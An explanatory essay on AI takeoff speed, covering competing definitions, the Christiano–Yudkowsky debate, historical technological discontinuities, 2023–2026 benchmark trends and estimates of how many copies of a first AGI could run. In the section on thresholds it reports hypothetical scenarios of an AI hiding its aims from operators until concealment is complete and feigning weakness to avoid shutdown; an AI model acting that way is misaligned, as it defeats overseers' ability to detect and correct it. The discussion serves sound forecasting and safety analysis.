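# Gradual or fast takeoff: how the number and cost of powerful AI systems shape the impact of the first AGI

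## What takeoff speed means and what decides it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from clearly useful to far beyond human ability. Forecasters disagree about how long this period would last, with some expecting days and others decades. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to clear evidence of danger and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm. He adds that it gives AI progress less time to spread around the world, which raises the chance that one developer or state gains the power to dominate the rest.

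The speed of takeoff depends on how many copies of an AGI can run and what each costs, as well as on how capable it is. Suppose the same AGI could arrive in two ways, in a world where an expert earns $100 an hour. In the first, the developer can run ten million copies on the first day, each doing an expert's work for $1 an hour, for a total of $10 million an hour. In the second, the developer can run a thousand copies at $1,000 an hour each, for a total of $1 million an hour. Employers in the first case have reason to reorganise almost every kind of office work at once. In the second, hardly anyone would replace a worker, although the developer might still use its copies on problems for which it cannot hire enough people. Much of the dispute about takeoff is over which case is closer to what will happen, and how long the second would take to turn into the first.

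### Compute, tokens and human-equivalent workers

Developers pay for computation, or "compute", at two points. They pay for training compute once, to create a model, and for inference compute each time somebody uses it. Engineers count both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and every token takes inference compute. This includes the tokens a model writes to itself while working through a problem, which the user may never see.

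For a long time developers improved their systems mainly by raising training compute. They now also rely on inference scaling, which means using more inference compute on each task to get better results from a model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, distinguishes two ways to use the extra compute. A developer can use it at deployment, to answer each request. Each copy then needs more hardware, so the same chips can run fewer copies and the first human-level system costs more to run. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) likewise argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid scaling at deployment would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. Alternatively, the developer can use the extra compute internally, letting a model work at length on a task and then training the next model on the results. The released copies may then stay cheap to run.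 Two developers could therefore reach the same ability but have very different numbers of usable copies.

Comparing copies of an AI with people requires a common unit. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does the work of one human in a stated occupation. The occupation has to be stated because a system may do a translator's day of work in minutes but struggle for hours with an accountant's. Davidson's unit is the remote-worker equivalent, since software without a body cannot do physical labour. If people and AI together make as much progress on some software in a month as 1,000 people would have made without AI, their joint output is 1,000 remote-worker equivalents. He counts joint output because, until AI can do everything, people and machines make each other more productive, and there may be no fact about how much of the output came from the AI alone.

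### Three definitions of takeoff speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence and classified it by duration. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter, says a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by how hard the system is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance. The start and end of takeoff are less precisely defined than these durations, and the research group AI Impacts observes that the criteria for takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous.

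In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, instead defined takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval (and, similarly, over eight years before it does so over two). The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise any takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because that year is also the last of a four-year stretch in which output at least doubled. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent times, and doubling in one year means growth of 100%.

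Davidson restates this as a ratio between successive doubling times. If the world economy takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In the historical series he uses, the ratios between 1100 and 1913 run from 2 to 3, and later ratios are all below 2. He also credits AI Impacts with finding a plausible ratio above 4 around the agricultural revolution. The two versions of the test can give different results. The sequence above passes Christiano's four-before-one test for slow takeoff, because the two-year doubling falls inside a four-year interval that ends before the one-year doubling begins, but the step from eight years to two is fast by Davidson's ratio.

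For his main measure, however, Davidson leaves output aside. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts the clock when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops it when the same holds for all of them, or 100%. Several words in this definition carry a precise meaning:

- A task's weight is its share of all the money that people earned in 2020. Automating 20% of cognitive tasks would, on his rough arithmetic, add about $10 trillion a year to world output.
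- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging the work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" demands more than "perform". If AI can perform half of all tasks but the world has only enough compute to run one copy, AI cannot automate half of all tasks. There must be enough copies to replace everyone who does them.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Starting at 5% might reflect a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition.

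Bostrom starts measuring takeoff roughly where Davidson stops, so one forecast can get several labels. Davidson's median guess is three years from 20% to 100%, with a 10% chance of under about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He then expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, which would be "moderate" on Bostrom's scale if it takes months. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that many people, including its writer, used to call the kind of scenario Davidson models a slow takeoff. "Gradual" means only that there are no jumps, so a gradual takeoff can still be very fast. The review compares Davidson's scenario to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

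### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

These definitions cover two kinds of takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly the abilities of the best AI systems rise, regardless of how people use them. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI changes output, science, military power or daily life. Bostrom's definition concerns capability and Christiano's concerns impact. Davidson's falls between the two because it requires enough copies to replace the workers, but not that anyone actually replaces them.

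A rapid capability takeoff makes a rapid impact takeoff more likely, but the report describes how either could be rapid while the other is gradual. Regulation, safety concerns or a shortage of equipment could keep advanced systems out of the economy for decades after they exist. Delays might also shrink as systems improve, so that the effects of many years of progress arrive together. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important. He also thinks it is harder to forecast, because doing so requires further assumptions about laws, physical equipment and the labour of fitting AI into existing work. These assumptions differ between domains. For example, a lack of factories might hold back AI's contribution to technology in general while hardly limiting the military advantage of whoever controls the AI.

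World output is the usual measure of impact because it correlates with military power and technological progress, and because statisticians already track it. One of Davidson's measures is the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5% to 20%. Growth has not averaged 5% over any five-year period since the one ending in 1974, so a sustained return to that level would be noticeable. But output can lag well behind AI's abilities, and it can also mislead about how smooth the underlying progress was. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the second problem by dividing the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. While the AI-driven part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely changes total output.

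A made-up example shows the size of this effect. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output rises by only 16% over the first two years, then by 80% in the third year, and more than quintuples in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins soon after the second year, with no four-year doubling before it, so this counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. If AI output had only doubled each year, a four-year doubling would have come first and the takeoff would have counted as slow. The result is therefore sensitive to how fast AI's contribution grows from a small base, even when that growth rate is constant.

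### Two hard cases

The definitions of takeoff speed work least well when a catastrophe occurs without any earlier sign in ordinary growth figures, or when an AGI is too expensive for anyone to use.

| Definition | Ordinary growth, then sudden catastrophe | AGI exists but costs too much to use |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Fast, if only hours or days separate human level from superintelligence | The clock is already running |
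| Christiano | Fast, if whatever the AI builds counts as world output | No takeoff yet |
| Davidson | Possibly slow, if AI could have automated much work for years but did not | AI can perform 100% of tasks but cannot automate them |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, holds the view in the middle column. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he objected to the suggestion that believers in fast takeoff expect growth to leap from 3% a year to 3,000%. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% until everyone suddenly dies. He was happy to argue that output would not double over four years before it first doubled within one, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and officials take up the rest of the time, so a system that designs one in an hour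 changes little. Similarly, an AI's ability to build self-driving cars does not get them onto the roads. On this view, economic impact stays small until some system is capable enough to bypass the institutions in its way.

Even if this scenario is unlikely, it shows a difficulty: a government that waited for a four-year doubling as its warning would get none in Yudkowsky's world, although a record of what AI systems could do might have shown years of change. Davidson lists other intervals that might be more useful to someone worried about catastrophe, such as the time from a misaligned AI that blatantly seeks power to one able to cause an existential catastrophe. He concedes that his framework does not predict them directly.

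A costly AGI is the reverse case, in which ability arrives before impact. Davidson's measure of the share of tasks AI can perform leaves out cost because he expected AI to undercut human workers as soon as it could do their tasks. He estimated that enough compute to match a human brain already cost only about $10 an hour. In a footnote, he allows that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run, with the price falling over time. In that case, he writes, it is more meaningful to track when automation becomes profitable. Inference scaling at deployment has made this footnote much more important than it looked in 2023.

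### AGI at any price and AGI at cost parity

"The first AGI" can mean either the first system able to do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human, whatever the price, or the first able to do so at cost parity. Cost parity is the point at which AI does a given job for the same cost as a human of equal skill. Occupations reach it at different times because their wages differ, as does the compute each job takes.

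Suppose three forecasters agree on every fact about the future. AGI first works in year 0, when the world can run a thousand copies, each costing ten times an expert's wage. Every year after that, the compute needed per copy halves, the stock of chips doubles, and the price of using a chip stays the same. The cost of a copy therefore halves each year, and the number of copies the world can run quadruples.

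Suppose three forecasters agree about the technology and economics but date AGI by different events. The first dates it by ability and answers "year 0". The second waits for cost parity, which requires a tenfold fall in cost and takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, years if cost halves every year. The third waits until AI could replace a billion workers, which requires a millionfold increase in copies and takes about ten years if the number of copies quadruples every year. Their answers therefore span a decade. They will also disagree about speed, because the transition to a billion workers lasts ten years when counted from the first AGI at any price but less than seven when counted from cost parity. When comparing forecasts, it helps to check which event each forecaster had in mind.

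### The accounting rule

One calculation underlies all such comparisons:

**copy count = compute available for inference ÷ compute per human-equivalent worker**

The copy count is the number of human-equivalent workers that the available compute can run at once. Analysts often estimate it in tokens. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) divide the tokens that AI systems process in a day by the tokens that a human worker effectively processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. Because the AI figure covers a full day of machine time, the result already accounts for AI's ability to work without sleep. The result holds only for tasks that AI can already do, so a count of several million "digital workers" on a narrow set of tasks is not evidence that several million general-purpose workers are available.

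Other work estimates the numerator and denominator separately. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* addresses the numerator, the number of tokens per second the world could produce with its existing chips. For the denominator, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a 2026 post on electricity demand, proposes tracking whether future systems can stay between the low millions and low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. That range spans about a factor of ten, so any copy count based on it would too.

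The rule also explains the difference between the two arrivals imagined at the start. If tokens cost $8 per million and a human working day lasts eight hours, a copy costing $1 an hour uses a million tokens per workday, and ten million such copies use ten trillion. A copy costing $1,000 an hour uses a billion tokens per workday, and a thousand such copies use one trillion. The first developer runs 10,000 times as many copies, mostly because each one uses a thousandth as many tokens. Its total token capacity is only ten times larger.

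Tokens are a convenient but imperfect proxy for compute, because a larger model typically uses more compute per token. The denominator is therefore tokens per workday multiplied by compute per token. The numerator depends partly on the developer's choices, since chips training the next model cannot run the current one. The hourly cost of a copy is the compute it uses in an hour times the price of that compute. If engineers cut the compute per worker tenfold and chip prices hold steady, the same hardware runs ten times as many copies at a tenth of the cost each, even though the AGI is no more capable.

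## Whether weaker systems come first

The accounting rule also applies to systems just short of AGI. If millions of them are already at work when the first AGI arrives, it will add much less than it would without them. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a companion to his 2018 essay, Christiano attributes most of the disagreement about takeoff to different views of the period before AGI. He expects weaker AI to radically transform the world before anyone builds powerful AGI. As he understands them, his opponents expect the world just before AGI to look much as it did in 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

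### Christiano's argument

Christiano reasons from three premises:

- It is easier to build a slightly worse version of a technology than the full version.
- Many people are trying to build AGI, so somebody will build the worse version first.
- A slightly worse AGI would be almost as valuable as the full version, and would raise economic growth and military power almost as much.

If all three hold, AI transforms the world before the first AGI exists.

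The essay also makes the argument in terms of money, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of their debate. Suppose a developer could raise $100 billion to train an AGI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth somebody's while to raise $50 billion for a system that could transform the world but not take it over, because it would have earned six months of enormous profits. Investors seeking such profits, or a state seeking a military advantage, would fund the weaker system as soon as it became possible.

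The conclusion fails if any one of the premises does. A bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river is easier to build than a complete one, and somebody could build it first, but nobody could use it to cross. Slow and unreliable cars, by contrast, found buyers long before good ones existed. Much of the debate is about whether systems weaker than AGI would be more like the unfinished bridge or the early cars.

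### Why a gradual takeoff means more change sooner

Christiano uses "slow takeoff" to mean that AI will have a larger effect on the world at an earlier date, although the name suggests that change will come late. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040 in either case, and set world output in 2034 at 100. If takeoff is fast, output might grow at 3% a year and reach about 113 in 2038. If takeoff is gradual, output might double to 200 by 2038 and double again by 2040, so people in 2038 would see far more upheaval.

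Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because the date of superintelligence is in dispute. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come at a later date. In his version of the graph, the gradual curve starts rising a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later. The two descriptions are compatible because Christiano counts backwards from superintelligence and Yudkowsky counts forwards from the present.

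A gradual takeoff would leave more time for safety research and spread control more widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the outcome would then depend on many competing companies and states, whereas in a fast takeoff whoever had the first AGI would control what happened next.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that some weaker version always comes first, but he denies that its effect must be close to that of the full version. He compares AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 others and grows if it leads to 1.001. Starting from a million neutrons, ten thousand rounds would leave about 45 at the lower value and about 22 billion at the higher one. Yudkowsky says that there was an almost self-sustaining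 reactor before scientists in Chicago built the first self-sustaining one, but only an hour before, and that it produced little power.

He finds the same pattern in other inventions. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions. A system may therefore have 19 of the 20 insights needed for AGI without having 95% of an AGI's ability, let alone 95% of its impact.

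A system's circumstances can also create a threshold. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with aims of its own that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because it expects them to catch it. A slightly better system that can hide everything acts at once, so a smooth rise in the ability to conceal produces an abrupt change in behaviour. Astral Codex Ten adds that an AI might pretend to be weaker than it is so that people don't switch it off. Economic growth would then look low until the AI no longer needed to pretend, and then jump.

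Christiano agrees that nuclear weapons are an exception, and the biggest one he knows of. But there were good specific reasons to expect a jump with nuclear weapons, and he says he would be largely persuaded if the reasons to expect one in AI were anywhere near as strong. He also applies his argument to self-improvement, the process that Yudkowsky most often compares to a chain reaction. He told Yudkowsky that if some system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and the earlier system would have been the one to take off.

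Yudkowsky answers that "earlier" could mean five days rather than five years. This is a fair objection to the argument on its own, since a worse version could be easier to build and still arrive only slightly sooner. Christiano argues for years rather than days based on the amount of effort going into AI and the usefulness of imperfect systems.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for fast takeoff. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech", in Yudkowsky's phrase, but nowhere near 10% of human impact on the world. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the planet, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. The second increase also took only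 about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of the history of AI research, which began in the 1950s, would be about one year, although the blog admits that this comparison of timescales is forced.

If the system just below AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless and takeoff would probably be fast. Christiano thinks it would be nothing like one, because chimpanzees did not evolve to do science. Evolution selected them for success in the lives they lead, and it could not favour an ability merely because that ability would be useful many generations later. A small change could therefore greatly improve an ability that had not been selected for. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find such changes early. Christiano thinks the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would almost certainly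 have given its owner a decisive advantage in 2018.

Yudkowsky grants that deliberate effort should alter the curve somewhat, but he draws a different lesson from evolution. Natural selection produced humans by adding fairly few genes to an animal fitted for a chimpanzee's life, so he concludes that some small design changes must turn a narrow mind into a very general one, whatever the designer is aiming at. Developers might come across such a change before less general systems have had time to transform the economy.

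Christiano's reply weakens the comparison with evolution as evidence for a jump, but it does not show that progress in AI must be smooth. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the comparison should carry little weight. That seems right, since we have only one example of evolution producing a technological species, and the two sides disagree about which of its features would apply to AI.

### A missing idea in a crowded field

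AGI might also depend on a single undiscovered idea. If the idea came late, developers would already own vast amounts of compute and could apply the idea at full scale almost immediately. Christiano calls this the "secret sauce" argument. He replies that single insights have played a fairly small part in past applications of AI and that he sees no reason why AGI should be different. Yudkowsky offers counterexamples, including the transformer (the neural network design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2 (a Google DeepMind system for predicting the shapes of proteins). He says AlphaFold 2 shocked its field because only DeepMind knew how to combine many existing techniques.

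Systems may also become far more capable once they are general enough to learn almost anything. Christiano expects developers to build such systems early, even if they are slow or expensive, because generality is so useful. He therefore expects the first fully general systems to be weak. Yudkowsky finds this plausible as a claim about technology, but objects that it doesn't show it would take years for someone to give the same design a hundred times more compute and get something much stronger.

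Christiano's answer assumes that many people are working on the problem. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go far better than earlier programs had. Christiano attributes the jump to a large laboratory entering a field whose best programs had come from individual programmers. He expects jumps to remain common within individual AI projects but to be rare at the frontier, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He expects the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AGI arrives. He told Yudkowsky that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

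This reply depends on what counts as the field. Many people were working on flight in 1903 if balloons and airships count, but few were working on powered aeroplanes. AI as a whole could likewise be crowded while only a few people pursue the approach that eventually works. Christiano responds that a new approach usually starts out worse than the established one and takes work to catch up, so in an important field people notice it and invest in it before it overtakes. That seems a reasonable expectation for work done in public, but a laboratory that keeps its results secret could more easily surprise everyone else.

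### Regulation and the value of weaker systems

Yudkowsky argues that institutions would keep AI's economic impact small, which counts against the premise that a weaker system would have a large effect. He gives Bitcoin as an example of an invention clever enough to get around the rules, whereas a slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have been illegal.

Christiano replied that better AI could help produce factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and the contents of data centres. Some governments might refuse to let anyone build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. He also thought AI companies could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue just by attracting money that firms already spend on technology research. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and pointed out that every developed country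 rejects open borders despite the large economic gains he expects from them.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, his argument mainly concerns impact takeoff, not capability takeoff. Christiano said his main update from the debate was that Yudkowsky expects a model able to end the world to appear suddenly, but doesn't expect this of a hugely profitable model. Economic data is therefore a poor way to settle their dispute in advance.

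Christiano gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. Elsewhere, he has put the chance at about 30% by his own test of output doublings, and the chance of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes at 10% to 20%.

### How often past technologies jumped

Christiano says his basic argument has a great historical track record. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for exceptions. The researchers collected technologies that seemed to have advanced abruptly, chose one or more measures for each, such as the height of the tallest structure, and extended the past trend. They then calculated how many years early each advance had come, compared with that trend. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years,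 which is a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

| Size of discontinuity | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 20 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 15 (39%) |
| At least 100 years and robust | 12 (32%) |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten events that produced all the discontinuities in the last row: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missiles and a high-temperature superconductor.

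These percentages overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) says its cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities, and treats its result as a loose upper bound. A LessWrong post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, separately counts 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies. It estimates that about 4 of them, or 8% of the technologies, would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust discontinuities. AI Impacts may also have missed some jumps because it examined some trends only over short periods, but this error is smaller.

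How far ahead of its time a technology appears also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following the steeper, accelerating curve that fits warships of the period.

Some of the details favour Christiano. Grace reports that large robust discontinuities supplied only about 14% of the progress in the trends, even though the sample was chosen for its jumps. Features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. This fits Christiano's claim that jumps are more common in qualities that nobody is trying hard to improve. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement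 in the cost of an explosion of a given size. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 is better evidence for Yudkowsky. Ships had been gradually getting faster for decades, and aeroplanes had been improving more quickly since 1903. But an aeroplane could not compete for the Atlantic speed record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one could, it crossed roughly four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Years of steady improvement in aeroplane speed affected the record all at once because range had passed a threshold. Grace notes that an observer following both trends could have predicted a similar jump when missiles became able to cross the ocean.

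She also lists features of nuclear weapons that may explain their jump. They used a newly discovered source of energy, spending rose sharply, scientists understood the possibility only when a huge project was already worthwhile, and the weapons needed a critical mass of material. AI differs in at least one of these respects, because companies have been pursuing AGI openly for years. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI has anything like a critical mass.

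The AI Impacts study counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it represents at least ten years of progress. A system that delivered five years of AI progress overnight would not qualify, but it would leave governments and safety researchers almost no time to react. The historical record therefore makes a jump of a century's progress look unlikely, but it gives little guidance about jumps of a few years.

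### The record from 2023 to 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find bets that would distinguish their views, but largely failed. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would go from nearly useless to slightly more useful and keep improving. He suggested that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of 2021, might quickly reach a value below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

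AI systems that fall short of AGI have since become very valuable. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. This revenue comes from much more than coding, so it does not test the Codex forecast directly, but it supports the premise that imperfect systems can be worth a great deal. The growth is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because he had said he would be only mildly surprised to see AI become "a pretty big deal" within ten years without AGI.

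Investment has also grown as Christiano expected. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, puts the increase in the four companies' capital spending over 2025 at 77%. Capital spending is not research spending, but the increase is far below the tenfold rise in one year that would have moved him towards Yudkowsky's view. World output has not grown at anything near the 19% a year needed to double in four years, so his main forecast remains untested.

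The best evidence on capability comes from benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the best score rising from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch found that progress became about 90% faster after April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists a score of 167 for OpenAI's latest flagship, so the rise since GPT-5 has continued at about that rate.

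Single benchmarks can move far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best frontier system scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In the foundation's later results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The first and last figures are comparable, because the foundation measured Astra's 62.7% with its standard test software and treats it as the like-for-like score. At 15 points a year, Epoch's index would have risen by less than eight points over the same period.

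A smooth rise in ability can produce such a jump. If winning a game takes 50 correct decisions in a row, a system that gets each decision right 90% of the time wins about 0.5% of games, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. At 97.6% per decision it wins about 30%, and at 99.1% about 63%. An improvement of about nine percentage points per decision therefore takes the system from almost never winning to winning most games. ARC-AGI-3 is more complicated than this, and part of the rise in its scores may reflect developers working on that kind of task once the benchmark was public.

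The steady index supports Christiano's claim that slightly worse systems come first. Even ARC-AGI-3 had an intermediate stage, since Claude Opus 5 scored 30% six weeks before Astra scored 63%. But an average over many benchmarks tends to look smooth even if scores on individual benchmarks jump, and the practical value of a point on the index varies. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's view with a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes society completely.

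Choosing a suitable scale afterwards does not remove this difficulty. If we treat the ARC-AGI-3 scores as chances of success and convert them to odds, the odds rose about threefold a month both before and after July, which looks steady. But in March only the first point on that line existed, so nobody could have used it to predict the result. Changing the surrounding software also made a large difference. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation recorded 99.9% for the same model using context-management features designed by OpenAI. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky expects on a larger scale, where one added component turns a partial success into an almost complete one.

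The effect of these jumps on takeoff depends on whether different tasks reach their thresholds together. Suppose the economy consists of 100 equally valuable tasks, and AI takes six months to go from failing to succeeding at each one. If the thresholds are spread evenly over ten years, AI takes on about ten tasks a year and its total contribution grows smoothly. If they all fall within the same year, the total jumps too. Christiano's position is closer to the first case, and the variety of the economy gives some reason to expect it. Yudkowsky's is closer to the second, because he thinks most of the tasks depend on one general ability. AI research could also matter more than any other task. If it crossed its threshold early, progress on the remaining tasks might speed up before AI had improved at most of them.

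## How many copies of the first AGI could run

The number of copies of the first AGI that existing hardware could run depends partly on whether the last obstacle to building AGI is hardware or software.

### Hardware-limited and software-limited arrivals

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast by several AI researchers that computers more powerful than a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that software with human-level abilities would follow within about two more decades. Sandberg notes in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his own account of the argument, that critics usually attack the second step, because people can have fast computers without knowing how to write the software. He and Shulman pointed out that this disagreement also bears on how many copies of the first human-level AI could run.

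Suppose first that hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI. Programmers can then build one as soon as they have a powerful enough computer, so the first one appears on the largest machine its makers can afford. They have little computing power left for a second copy, and the AI population can grow only as fast as hardware does.

If software is the last obstacle, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers search for the missing ideas. By the time somebody finds them, there is already enough hardware to run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions of it. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang".

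Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and 2030 is the first year a developer can afford a machine that runs one human-level AI. If the software is ready by then, a fixed budget runs one copy in 2030, two in 2032 and 32 in 2040. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the same budget runs 1,024 copies from the start.

This is why they expected the transition to be softer if AGI arrived early. AGI can arrive early only if software is not much of an obstacle, and in that case little spare hardware will have built up. Someone pessimistic about software should expect AGI to come late and the transition to be sharp. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. He also warned that when AI research seems stuck, hardware keeps accumulating, but few people will maintain precautions against a breakthrough that looks unlikely.

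The argument works best if creating an AI takes about as much computing as running one, which may be true of a program that people write by hand. Present AI systems take far more computing to train than to run, so a developer with barely enough chips to train an AGI would still have many more than it needs to run a single copy. Even a hardware-limited AGI would therefore arrive with an overhang, and we can estimate its size from the details of the training run.

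### What the training cluster can run

A language model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A "dense" model uses all of them for every token. Generating one token with a dense model of N parameters takes about 2N operations, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because it also requires calculating how to adjust every parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

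If the training run lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND ÷ T operations a second. Dividing this by the cost of generating one token gives the rate at which the same cluster could run the finished model:

**tokens per second = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T**

For a given amount of training data and training time, the number of copies that can run on the training cluster doesn't depend on the model's parameter count. A model with twice as many parameters takes twice as much compute to run, but its developer also needed a cluster twice as large to train it.

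Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster that does this in 100 days performs about 5.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Generating one token takes 10¹² operations, so the same cluster can generate about 5.2 million tokens per second, enough to run 520,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. This estimate does not show whether each copy could do the work of one person.

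Model size still matters indirectly, because developers usually train larger models on more data. Davidson has estimated that the compute used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at ten words a second each. He expected that a successor with ten times the parameters and ten times the data could run as about 3 million copies on its own training cluster. The increase is tenfold because, of these two changes, only the data affects the result of the formula.

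### Estimates from 2022 and 2023

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden (2023) applied the same reasoning to a year-long training run on a quarter of the world's AI chips. He took the world's total as 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, and assumed that chips reach half their theoretical speed and that developers use 20 tokens of training data per parameter, the ratio for DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla model. These assumptions give a model with about 11 trillion parameters, trained on 220 trillion tokens. The chips that trained it could then generate about 22 million tokens a second, which Finnveden summarises as "at least ~20 million".

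This is about four times the rate in the worked example. Finnveden's model has 15 times as much training data, which raises the rate, but training takes about three and a half times as long, which lowers it.

Finnveden treats his estimate as a rough lower bound, because the world could run more copies of an AGI that took less compute to train. If the first AGI took only a hundredth as much compute to train, the same assumptions would make it a tenth of the size. Its own training cluster would run fewer copies, but a quarter of the world's chips could generate ten times as many tokens as they could with the larger model. He adds that many of the world's chips might lack the memory for the larger model, although some chips that could not train it might still run it.

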